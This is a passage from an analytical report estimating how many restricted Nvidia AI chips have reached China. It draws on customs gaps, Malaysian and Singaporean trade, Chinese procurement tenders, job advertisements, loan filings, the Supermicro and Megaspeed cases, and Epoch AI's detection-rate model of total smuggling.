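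Juniewicz fairly describes the trade data as "consistent with" smuggling. Smuggling is a better explanation than valuation or timing, and seizures show that smugglers do mislabel servers in Malaysia. But $3.2 billion is not a lower bound on smuggling, because re-exports through Hong Kong or Singapore could account for part of it, and some of the servers may have had no restricted chips.

### From dollars to chips

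To convert the gap into a number of chips, an analyst has to guess which chips the servers held. Epoch AI estimates that the alleged Supermicro smuggling scheme involved about 80,000 chips worth $2.5 billion, or about $31,000 and 1.76 H100e per chip. The table applies this ratio and three others to the $3.2 billion gap. The second row uses two smaller smuggling cases, and the third uses Epoch AI's figures for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation.

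| Assumed chips | Value per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro mix, about half B200s | $31,000 | 102,000 | 180,000 |
| H100s only | $25,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Megaspeed mix, about 80% B200s | $34,000 | 94,000 | 209,000 |
| H20s only | $12,000 | 267,000 | 40,000 |

The H20 row has the most chips and by far the least computing power. It also matters for whether the imports were legal, because Chinese companies could buy H20s openly until April 2025. For restricted chips, the estimates run from 128,000 to 209,000 H100e. If Chinese importers declared smugglers' resale prices instead of the manufacturer's, the Supermicro estimate would fall to between 90,000 and 120,000 H100e.

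The Malaysian seizures show how much the value of a server can vary. The October servers were worth about $407,000 each, and the June servers about $180,000 at the same exchange rate. If every server held eight chips, that is about $51,000 per chip for October and $22,000 for June.

Smuggled chips in court cases and press investigations total about 282,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. Adding the 180,000 H100e behind the trade gap to that figure would be a mistake, because some of the same chips may have passed through Malaysia and appeared in China's import records. The total would be 462,000 H100e if both figures were accurate and had no chips in common, but only 282,000 if every chip behind the trade gap also appeared in a known case. Customs data don't list serial numbers, so an analyst cannot tell how far the two figures overlap.

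The trade gap is more useful as a check on Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling, which has a median of 660,000 H100e. A flow of 180,000 H100e through one country would be about 27% of that median. That share is plausible, but the same flow would also fit a much higher or lower total.

### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

Trade data had already caused alarm in the spring of 2025. Lennart Heim, who researches computing and AI policy, noticed that Taiwan had exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. That was up 366% from a year earlier, and from only $3.4 million in March 2023. The monthly total reached $2.74 billion in April, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. The second article calls the goods GPUs, although the first gives the Taiwanese trade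 agency's category as computer systems.

US officials were already worried about Malaysia when the surge came. They had asked its government to monitor every shipment of high-end Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. But Taiwan's figures only showed computers leaving for Malaysia, not whether they contained AI chips, stayed there or went on to China.

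Buyers in Malaysia had legitimate reasons to import large numbers of servers. The country had attracted more than $25 billion of data-centre investment in 18 months, according to The Decoder. Buyers were also in a hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule, a US plan to limit chip exports to many countries, was due to take effect in May. The surge may have included orders they would otherwise have placed later in the year. The Commerce Department announced in May that it would drop the rule, and *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) formally rescinded it.

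Malaysia's data centres could have housed all of these machines. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in January, March and April 2025 came to $5.7 billion. If these were all AI servers at the Supermicro value, they contained about 183,000 chips. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, those chips would need about 370 megawatts. The Diplomat put Malaysia's data-centre capacity at about 1,300 megawatts in mid-2025, with another 3,000 under development.

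Spare capacity does not prove that the servers stayed. Nvidia's inspection of Megaspeed's sites is one of the few direct checks. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000, or 63%. The rate for other importers could be very different. Still, the trade gap of $3.2 billion over two years is much less than the $5.7 billion that Taiwan exported in three months. Unless most of the smuggling is missing from the trade gap, data-centre building explains more of the surge than diversion does.

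Chinese companies could still have used servers that stayed in Malaysia. Fortune (2025) describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, used Nvidia chips in local data centres to build AI models, and planned to take the models home. Customs data would correctly place those chips in Malaysia, although a Chinese company had access to them.

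### Nvidia's sales in Singapore

In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed about 18% of its revenue, or some $23 billion, to customers in Singapore. It shipped only 1% to 2% of its sales there, as international companies often handle their invoices in Singapore and have the goods delivered elsewhere. Some commentators, especially after DeepSeek's success, took the 18% figure as a sign that chips were passing through Singapore to China, but it only shows where customers were billed.

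Confusing billing with shipping can produce a large error. At $25,000 per chip, the $23 billion that Nvidia billed to Singapore would buy more than 900,000 H100s, with about twice the computing power of all the foreign chips in ChinaTalk's count of China's legal purchases. The value of what Nvidia shipped to Singapore would buy about 50,000 to 100,000. Customs records avoid this mistake because they track where goods are shipped rather than where they are billed.

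Companies in Singapore may still have helped divert chips to China, despite the low shipping figure. Prosecutors there charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment, in deals worth around $390 million, according to Fortune (2025). A company in Singapore can arrange a diversion without the servers entering the country, so neither the 18% nor the 1% to 2% measures how many chips reached China through companies there.

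### Estimating where the world's chips end up

Customs records can also help estimate each country's share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page describes the AI Chip Imports explorer, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced in October 2026. The explorer combines customs records from around the world with estimates of domestic production. It indicates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

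In principle, the chips that remain in a country are those it makes plus those it imports, minus those it exports. Subtracting exports is essential because a chip can cross several borders before anyone uses it. A chip made in Taiwan might go to Mexico for assembly into a server and then to a data centre in Texas. Adding up imports alone would count it in both Mexico and the United States.

The 10% figure for China is about twice the share in Epoch AI's tally of chip owners, which leaves out smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling and ChinaTalk's figures for those chipmakers would raise the ownership share to nearly 10%. This agreement only weakly supports the smuggling estimate, because the two datasets may cover different periods and using the ends of the estimate's 90% interval instead of its median would give shares from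 8% to 14%.

The remaining 18% of the world's computing power is in other countries, including Malaysia. An analyst using the explorer to estimate how much computing power Chinese labs can use would need to add the chips the labs rent abroad and subtract any chips in China that serve foreign companies.

### Individual shipments

Records of individual shipments can be more informative than national totals because they may include a product description and the names of the seller and buyer. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade data and company records to trace restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one AI server.

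The table compares these shipments with the other trade evidence. The chip counts are based on the Supermicro value of about $31,000 per chip and the assumption that all the goods were AI servers or chips.

| Evidence | Period | Value | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments traced by C4ADS | 2023–2025 | $13.4 million | 430 |
| Two Malaysian seizures | June and October 2026 | about $25 million | 800 |
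| Gap between China's and Malaysia's records | 2024–2025 | $3.2 billion | 102,000 |
| Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia | Three months of 2025 | $5.7 billion | 183,000 |

The Malaysia gap is about 240 times as large as the trade C4ADS traced. Both figures could be right, because C4ADS counted only chips that the available documents named explicitly, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the true flow. Its search would miss a smuggler who wrote "electric components" on the form, so the 50 shipments probably over-represent sellers who were careless or saw no need to hide. Compared with the gap, the shipments are much stronger evidence that restricted chips moved along these routes, but much weaker evidence of how many did.

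Some shipment records name the buyer, but the name is more likely to be a trading company's than a lab's, because all the diversion cases known to Epoch AI went through middlemen.

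## Tenders, job advertisements and loan filings

Shipment records often name only a middleman, but Chinese universities and state bodies publish tenders that name the buyer. These public notices invite bids for a purchase or announce the winner. They often give the chip model, quantity and price, so they can be more precise than customs totals. However, most purchases that investigators have found this way involve a handful of chips at a university, not a cluster at an AI lab.

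### What each stage of a tender shows

A public purchase in China usually starts with an invitation that sets out what the buyer wants and how much it can spend. Suppliers submit bids, and the buyer publishes an award notice with the winner's name and the price. The two sides then sign a contract. The last stage is acceptance, when the buyer checks the delivered equipment against the contract.

| Stage | What the record shows | What could still be wrong |
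|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The buyer wanted the chips | No supplier may bid, or the buyer may cancel |
| Award or contract | A supplier agreed to provide them at a stated price | The supplier may fail to deliver or send something else |
| Acceptance | The buyer confirmed that they arrived | The buyer may later resell them |

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a brief from July 2026, distinguishes contracts that have been awarded from those that have not. It marks a contract for four A100s at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, as awarded, and Shanghai Maritime University's request for two A800s as not yet awarded. An analyst can infer that the academy probably bought the A100s, but only that the university wanted the A800s.

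News reports often describe an award as a purchase. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, that Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). The evidence for the purchase by the university, which does military research and has been on a US trade blacklist since 2001, was an award notice. Such a notice doesn't confirm that the chips were delivered or where they came from, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026). However, Baptista notes that Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce a winner. The supplier therefore probably had the two chips or knew where to get them.

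### What the searches found

In the largest search, C4ADS (2024) reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for an August 2024 *New York Times* investigation and identified 12 state-linked organisations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips after the October 2022 export rules. Reuters had reported 10 such buyers that April. Those buyers' chips came inside servers made by Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte, according to IT Brew's *Chinese universities bought banned AI chips* (2024).

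Neil Sahota, a UN adviser on AI, told IT Brew that some of the chips may have entered China before the ban. This could reasonably explain an A100, A800 or H800, because resellers could have kept legally imported stock, but not an H100, which Nvidia could never legally sell to China.

In its 2026 study, C4ADS examined contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and counted at least 56 restricted chips worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 each. Buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, which makes the chips harder to find. C4ADS describes four cases in detail, but only the state institute's four A100s are AI chips named in an awarded contract. The other two awards are for networking and storage equipment with a Huawei server, and for a facial-recognition server.

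Military records mention Nvidia more often. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, written for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and identified a network of 374 companies involved in the purchases. About 500 of the records show military units trying to obtain Nvidia hardware between 2019 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*. The export rules on AI chips began in 2022, so some of these attempts may have involved chips that the rules did not yet cover.

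News organisations published three more reviews in 2026. In March, Reuters reported that four universities had bought Supermicro servers with restricted chips. The Harbin Institute of Technology had bought eight A100s and Beihang University four, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. Two more universities had invited bids, but Rallies' *Chinese Military-Linked Universities Bought Super Micro Servers with Banned Nvidia A100 Chips* notes that the outcome was unclear. In June, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs With Ties to Military* identified at least seven universities that were seeking access to H200s. Reuters' November review covered 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026, including these purchases:

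| Buyer | Chips | Total price (yuan) | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200s | 874,700 | $61,500 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100s | 769,800 | $36,000 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 1 H100, with server | 355,000 | $50,000 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100s | 344,000 | $12,000 |

The table covers only 10 chips, but its prices are useful for other estimates. The two H200s cost about two-thirds more per chip than the street price of $37,000 in the autumn of 2025, and more than twice the roughly $25,000 that Nvidia receives for a Hopper chip. Buyers of one or two chips don't get bulk discounts, so a large lab may pay less. But an analyst who divides a Chinese company's spending by Nvidia's price could overstate its purchases twofold or more.

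The counts from these searches shouldn't be added together, because Beihang appears in all three of the 2026 news reviews, Northwestern Polytechnical appears in two, and C4ADS's search period overlaps with Reuters' first review. A supplier's name alone also doesn't establish a purchase of Nvidia products. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partner companies had won bids to supply blacklisted organisations, but the records didn't show that every deal included Nvidia products.

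### Rented chips and disguised requests

Some tenders are for computing time. Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts in January for access to servers with eight H200s each, according to Baptista. The contracts cost 441,700 and 441,000 yuan. If each covered one server running day and night, the school paid about $1.50 per GPU-hour. Buying eight H200s at the price the university agreed to in October would have cost about eight times as much as one contract.

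These 16 chips count only towards the university's reachable compute. The records gave little information about where the rented servers were. A supplier can also rent the same server to one university in spring and another in autumn, so an analyst who adds up rental contracts may count one machine several times.

Other buyers avoid naming the chip. Analysts at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found tenders from at least seven institutions that asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory. According to Live in the Future, a website that described the study, no Chinese chip had that much memory, but Nvidia's H200 does. The specification is strong evidence that the buyers wanted a foreign chip. They may have wanted one other than the H200 if another foreign chip on the Chinese market, such as a later version of the H20, had the same amount of memory.

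Costello also found American chips listed as parts of "domestic" servers. A search for Nvidia product names alone would therefore miss some purchases. Searching by memory size would catch more of them, but would also turn up invitations to tender that no supplier could legally fulfil.

### Why the searches miss private labs

Universities and government bodies have to publish their tenders, but private companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance can buy or rent thousands of chips without publishing anything. Bloomberg's report about Moonshot using 20,000 chips from Alibaba, for example, relied on unnamed sources.

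Private deals can be far larger than those in the tender searches. Yicai Global's *China's Hanbang Tech Jumps by Limit After Penning GPU Server Deal* describes a contract worth $411.7 million, about 240 times the value of the 56 chips that C4ADS counted. The contract became public because it involved a listed company. Tansun Tech, another listed company, disclosed an even larger project and estimated its equipment costs at up to 4 billion yuan. It didn't name the customer that would use the computing power, so outsiders couldn't tell which lab would get the cluster.

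The 56 chips are also a tiny fraction of estimated smuggling. ChinaTalk's revised median estimate is that 312,000 H100e were smuggled in 2025. At that rate, about 169,000 H100e would have entered China during the six and a half months that C4ADS studied. Even if each of the 56 chips matched an H100, together they would be about 1/3,000 of that amount. Tender searches could never have found most of the chips in ChinaTalk's estimate, so the gap doesn't mean the estimate is too high.

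The searches are more useful for estimating prices and availability than for estimating how many chips a lab has bought. If several universities can buy H100s from little-known local resellers, a lab with more money and better contacts can probably buy them too.

### Planned and installed chips in Xinjiang

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported on plans for far more chips than any university had requested. It examined investment approvals, tenders and company filings for 39 data centres, mostly in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. The plans included more than 115,000 H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. One state-owned site in Xinjiang's Yiwu County would account for about 70% of the capacity, or roughly 80,500 chips.

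Bloomberg found no evidence that anyone had acquired the chips mentioned in the Asia Business Daily headline *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. The article reports this directly below the headline, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily add 115,000 chips to China's total.

People familiar with US investigations told Bloomberg they doubted that any smuggling network could supply more than 100,000 restricted processors. Two senior Biden administration officials put the number of such chips in China at about 25,000. This argument against the plans is now weaker, because Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100e. The 39 projects would have needed about 17% of that. Enough chips for the projects probably reached China, but that is not evidence that they went to Xinjiang.

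The companies also had reasons to propose large clusters. Local officials offered investors incentives, including a 20% discount on electricity. Describing a large, advanced cluster in an application takes little effort and may make a project look more attractive. Even a serious company may build in stages. One developer, Nyocor, planned 625 H100 servers with about 5,000 chips, but only 250 of those servers were in the first phase.

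The figures in some plans look doubtful. In June 2025, the company Urumqi Jiangsuan issued a tender for a computing hub in Xinjiang with a capacity of 20,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). According to a copy of a Reuters review, *Nvidia H200 AI Chips Impact Chinese University Recruitment of Top Talent*, the hub would combine more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 gaming cards and 4,500 servers with Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. If each Huawei server held eight chips, the servers alone would provide about 27,000 petaflops at 16-bit peak speed, more than the stated capacity of the whole hub. Either the servers held fewer chips or the plan's figures are inconsistent.

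Statements about finished data centres are better evidence, but they don't always identify the chips. Bloomberg cited Chinese government statements that a Xinjiang site already provided 24,000 petaflops, which Tom's Hardware equated to about 12,000 H100s. That conversion uses the H100's 8-bit speed. If the officials meant 16-bit operations, the figure would equal about 24,000 H100s. The capacity could also have come from Huawei's chips or a mixture of types.

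An estimate of installed chips should therefore count the Xinjiang plans as zero until there is evidence of delivery. Such plans can still help researchers decide which later records to look for. In July 2025, for example, a firm owned by the Binhai county government in eastern China invited bids for 48 servers with a total of 384 H200s, for delivery by the end of the year. An award or acceptance notice for that purchase would be much better evidence than the invitation.

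### Job advertisements

Companies sometimes mention their hardware when they recruit. Well-documented cases are rare, and the closest example in Reuters' reporting comes from a university. A professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertises that his laboratory owns eight H200s, according to NDTV's *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips*. He should know the number, and eight is plausible because it fills one standard server, but he may want the laboratory to sound well equipped to applicants.

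Job advertisements from companies are usually harder to interpret. Suppose a lab advertised for an engineer in Inner Mongolia to maintain "a cluster of thousands of cards" and asked for experience with Huawei's chip software. The advertisement would suggest where the lab had computing, which chip family it used and roughly when it needed staff. It would not give a reliable chip count, because "thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000 and might include cards that the lab rented or had not yet received.

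The phrase "experience with H100s preferred" in a job advertisement is weak evidence that the company has any H100s, since an engineer could have learned to use them elsewhere. "You will maintain our H100 servers" is stronger evidence because it refers to the company's own equipment.

Even a specific chip count in a job advertisement may not be new information. If High-Flyer advertised work on a 10,000-chip cluster, the advertisement could refer to the A100s that its Fire-Flyer paper had already described. In that case, an analyst who added the number to the published count would count the same chips twice. Advertisements are therefore most useful for deciding where to look for satellite images, power records or tenders.

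### The Shanghai loan filing

Unlike tenders, loan filings can reveal hardware at private companies, because a lender needs a record of what it can seize if the borrower doesn't pay. In November 2026, Bloomberg found a filing showing that Shanghai Shuoyao, a private firm, had pledged one of Nvidia's most powerful systems, a GB300 NVL72 rack, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank (The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). The rack was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed and to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman.

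A GB300 NVL72 contains 72 Blackwell chips, or about 180 H100e. It can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said such systems were too big to smuggle.

The filing included the rack's serial number, and Bloomberg traced the rack to Gigabyte, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*. Gigabyte said it had sent this rack to Malaysia as a licensed sample in late 2025. How it got from there to Shanghai remains unconfirmed, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) refers to "racks", so the company may have sent more than one.

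A loan filing that lists serial numbers is much stronger evidence than a tender, because the borrower, the bank's filing and the manufacturer all point to the same machine. Serial numbers could also help analysts avoid double counting, since the same number in a court case and a loan filing would refer to the same rack.

The loan amount is a poor guide to the number of chips. At the $70,000 per Blackwell chip that Will DePue assumed in his study of model weights, the rack would be worth about $5 million, little more than a third of the loan. An analyst who divided the loan by that price would have estimated 200 chips instead of 72. The bank may have accepted other security as well, or the rack may be worth far more in Shanghai, where nobody can buy one legally.

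Bloomberg also found a record in which a second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the same data centre when it obtained a 90 million yuan loan in late 2025. The lender was a finance-leasing firm owned by a local government agency. If the deal was a sale and leaseback, Kezhan no longer owned the server.

Neither record names the AI developer, if any, that used the chips. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", according to Stan. Shuoyao could have rented the rack to a lab, used it for its own work or left it idle. The filings therefore add at least one Blackwell rack to the known chips in China, but nothing to any particular lab's total. They also cover only companies that borrow against their hardware, which a lab with plenty of cash has less need to do.

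### The chips on China Telecom's network

In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava reported 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips on the network of the state-owned company China Telecom. It found them through monitoring systems linked to the network, according to Liu, in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*. The systems used DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia tool that reports the condition of chips to their operators. Lava could read the data because no password protected it, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Tiltott Nvidia chipeket találtak Kínában* (2026).

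The evidence for the chip type is fairly good because it came from software that communicates with the hardware. The number is also plausible, since 32 chips would fill four standard servers. They would amount to about 80 H100e.

Lava could not determine where the chips physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. A monitoring system in China can collect data from servers in another country. China Telecom also provides internet connections to other companies, so the chips may have belonged to a customer. The report is evidence that someone on the network had access to 32 B300s, but not that China Telecom owned them or that they were in China.

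Nvidia responded that chip smuggling was "a drop in the bucket". Lava's finding can't show whether that is true, because a search for unprotected monitoring pages misses every operator that sets a password, which a lab with thousands of restricted chips would have good reason to do.

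## Smuggling cases and the part that goes undetected

Prosecutors and journalists have traced far more restricted chips than the tender searches found. Epoch AI counted about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, in the cases made public by April 2026. Almost all of this total is alleged but not proved, and nearly 90% of it comes from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. To estimate total smuggling, analysts have to guess what share of it has become public.

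### Supermicro

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China without a licence: Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The department gives a value for deliveries to China only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when the defendants allegedly diverted at least $510 million of servers.

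Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion worth of servers contained 80,000 chips, or about 141,000 H100e. At the same ratio, $510 million worth would contain only about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e. If the allegations are right, the true figure is probably well above 29,000 H100e, because the indictment also alleges that most of the servers went to China and that the buyer couldn't store or use them all. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

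A rough electricity estimate supports the claim that the servers did not stay with the buyer. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, says the buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON. He calculates that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres together have a few hundred megawatts. This makes it unlikely that OBON was running the servers, but it doesn't show where they went.

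The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish the $2.5 billion figure, because a person can be guilty of conspiracy whatever the quantity. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. The trial could produce better figures, because prosecutors say they have messages in which the defendants discussed how many servers to order and where in China to send them. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself.

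### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It had imported at least 136,000 chips since 2023, worth at least $4.6 billion, but Nvidia's inspectors failed to find about 50,000 of them in late 2025. Epoch AI counts the missing chips as possible smuggling and estimates their computing power at about 111,000 H100e, because most appear to have been Blackwell chips.

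Chips that inspectors can't find may be in a warehouse they haven't visited. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang said the company had "counted every one". Nvidia hasn't published the number it found there. It told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Inspections can also mislead. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips reached China.

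The US Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia hardware after that. This is about 23,000 chips at $34,000 each, the figure in Epoch AI's entry for Megaspeed. Some of them may already be in the total of 136,000, which runs to November 2025.

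*Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, December 2026) describes company records of $13.3 billion in Nvidia hardware deals, nearly three times the value of the known imports. At $34,000 per chip, that would be about 390,000 chips. This would be a poor estimate of what Megaspeed received, because the records may include orders that never shipped.

The largest single claim comes from two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. According to Grunewald, they told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. If the mix of chips was the same as in the Supermicro case, that would be about 420,000 H100e, more than the total for all the cases on Epoch AI's list. No court has examined the claim. Nobody has established how many of these chips Megaspeed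 had bought, so adding all 240,000 to the list could count some chips twice.

### Singapore and the smaller cases

Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025 for allegedly misrepresenting the final destination of $390 million worth of Nvidia servers that went to Malaysia, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS. A conviction would show that the men lied to their suppliers, but not necessarily that the servers reached China.

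Epoch AI appears to split this case into two entries, $250 million for Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company, and $140 million for a man named Li Ming, which add up to exactly $390 million. Both chip counts work out to $25,000 per chip, which suggests that the analysts divided the value of the deals by the price of an H100. If the servers held other chips, the combined count of 15,600 would be wrong. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty, according to Grunewald.

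The table groups the cases on Epoch AI's list by the kind of evidence behind them. Epoch AI rounds its entries, so they don't add up exactly to the totals.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | Alleged; one guilty plea, one trial due in 2027 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Missing at an inspection; Nvidia says it later found nearly all |
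| Aperia and Li Ming | 15,600 | 15,600 | Alleged |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Admitted in a plea deal |
| ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor | 2,000 | 1,700 | Alleged in US prosecutions |
| Five sellers and brokers | 9,300 | 9,200 | Reported by journalists |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | |

Hao Global, which makes up about 0.6% of the total, is the only entry for which Epoch AI cites a plea deal as evidence that the chips reached China. The five sellers and brokers mostly described their own deals to reporters, and they may have exaggerated to impress customers or left out deals that could cause trouble.

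New cases have appeared since April. In November 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each held eight chips, the servers contained about 7,300 chips, nearly half as many as in the Singapore fraud case.

### Estimating total smuggling from known cases

Epoch AI made two estimates of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, one based on cases of diversion and one based on resale. Diversion means redirecting legally sold chips to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to receive them. The estimates cover only chips that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

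The diversion estimate starts with the 282,000 H100e in known cases. The analysts reduce this number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. They then divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled chips that ever appears in a court case or press investigation:

total smuggled = alleged H100e × share that reached China ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI's assumptions imply that 54% of the alleged chips arrived, or 153,000 H100e. On average, Epoch AI counts about three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the others, for a total of about 191,000 H100e. It then reduces that total by about a fifth because it assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate.

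The table uses a round figure of one half, or 141,000 H100e, and compares the results with Epoch AI's simulation.

| Detection rate | 141,000 ÷ detection rate | Epoch AI's diversion estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 176,000 | 180,000 (low end) |
| 25% | 564,000 | 530,000 (median) |
| 10% | 1.41 million | 1.6 million (high end) |

All three results are within about 12% of the simulation's. The calculation uses Epoch AI's own assumptions, so it does not confirm the estimate, but it shows that the range is wide mainly because the detection rate is uncertain. Lowering that rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the answer by eight. With the rate held at 25%, raising the share that reached China from 30% to 70% only increases the answer from 338,000 to 790,000.

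If Nvidia did find all of Megaspeed's chips, the number known to have arrived falls from 153,000 to about 109,000 H100e, and the estimate at a 25% detection rate falls from 612,000 to about 435,000. Nvidia could therefore settle much of the disagreement by publishing its count from the extra warehouses.

### Why Epoch AI assumed a detection rate of 25%

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI's analysts cited rates for other crimes, 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. They considered these closer matches than drug smuggling because diverting chips involves false business records. They also argued that detecting smuggling is easier than stopping it, since a smuggler caught on the tenth shipment may leave records of the first nine.

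The comparison with tax evasion is imperfect because tax authorities can estimate how much evasion their ordinary work misses by auditing people at random, while no one audits a random sample of AI chip buyers. The US agency that enforces the export rules had only six export-control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to Grunewald and Fist, and Chinese law limits what it can investigate in China. These constraints suggest a detection rate below 25%.

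On the other hand, selling restricted chips is legal within China, so sellers can advertise and talk to reporters. Large schemes are also easier to notice than small ones. If a few large schemes moved most of the chips, investigators could miss most smugglers and still detect most of the smuggled computing power.

The main text of Epoch AI's report gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. If the upper bound were 60%, the lowest result in the table would be 235,000 H100e instead of 176,000.

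The detection rate also changes whenever a case becomes public, even if no more chips have entered China. If smugglers brought in 660,000 H100e and half of the alleged chips arrived, known cases would have accounted for about 11% of the true total before the Supermicro indictment and about 21% after it. Cases from 2025 may still be under investigation, so the detection rate for that year will probably rise.

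A newly reported case may be part of the undetected smuggling that the estimate already includes. If so, the right response is mostly to raise the detection rate. If The Information's 240,000 chips amount to about 420,000 H100e, adding them to the detected total and keeping the 25% detection rate would raise the estimate by about 1.7 million H100e, even though it may already include those chips.

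### Estimating from the resale market

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI took most of its figures for 2024 from Grunewald and Fist, who based theirs on news reports and online listings. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and contacted 25 of them. The *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops a month later and spoke to 11.

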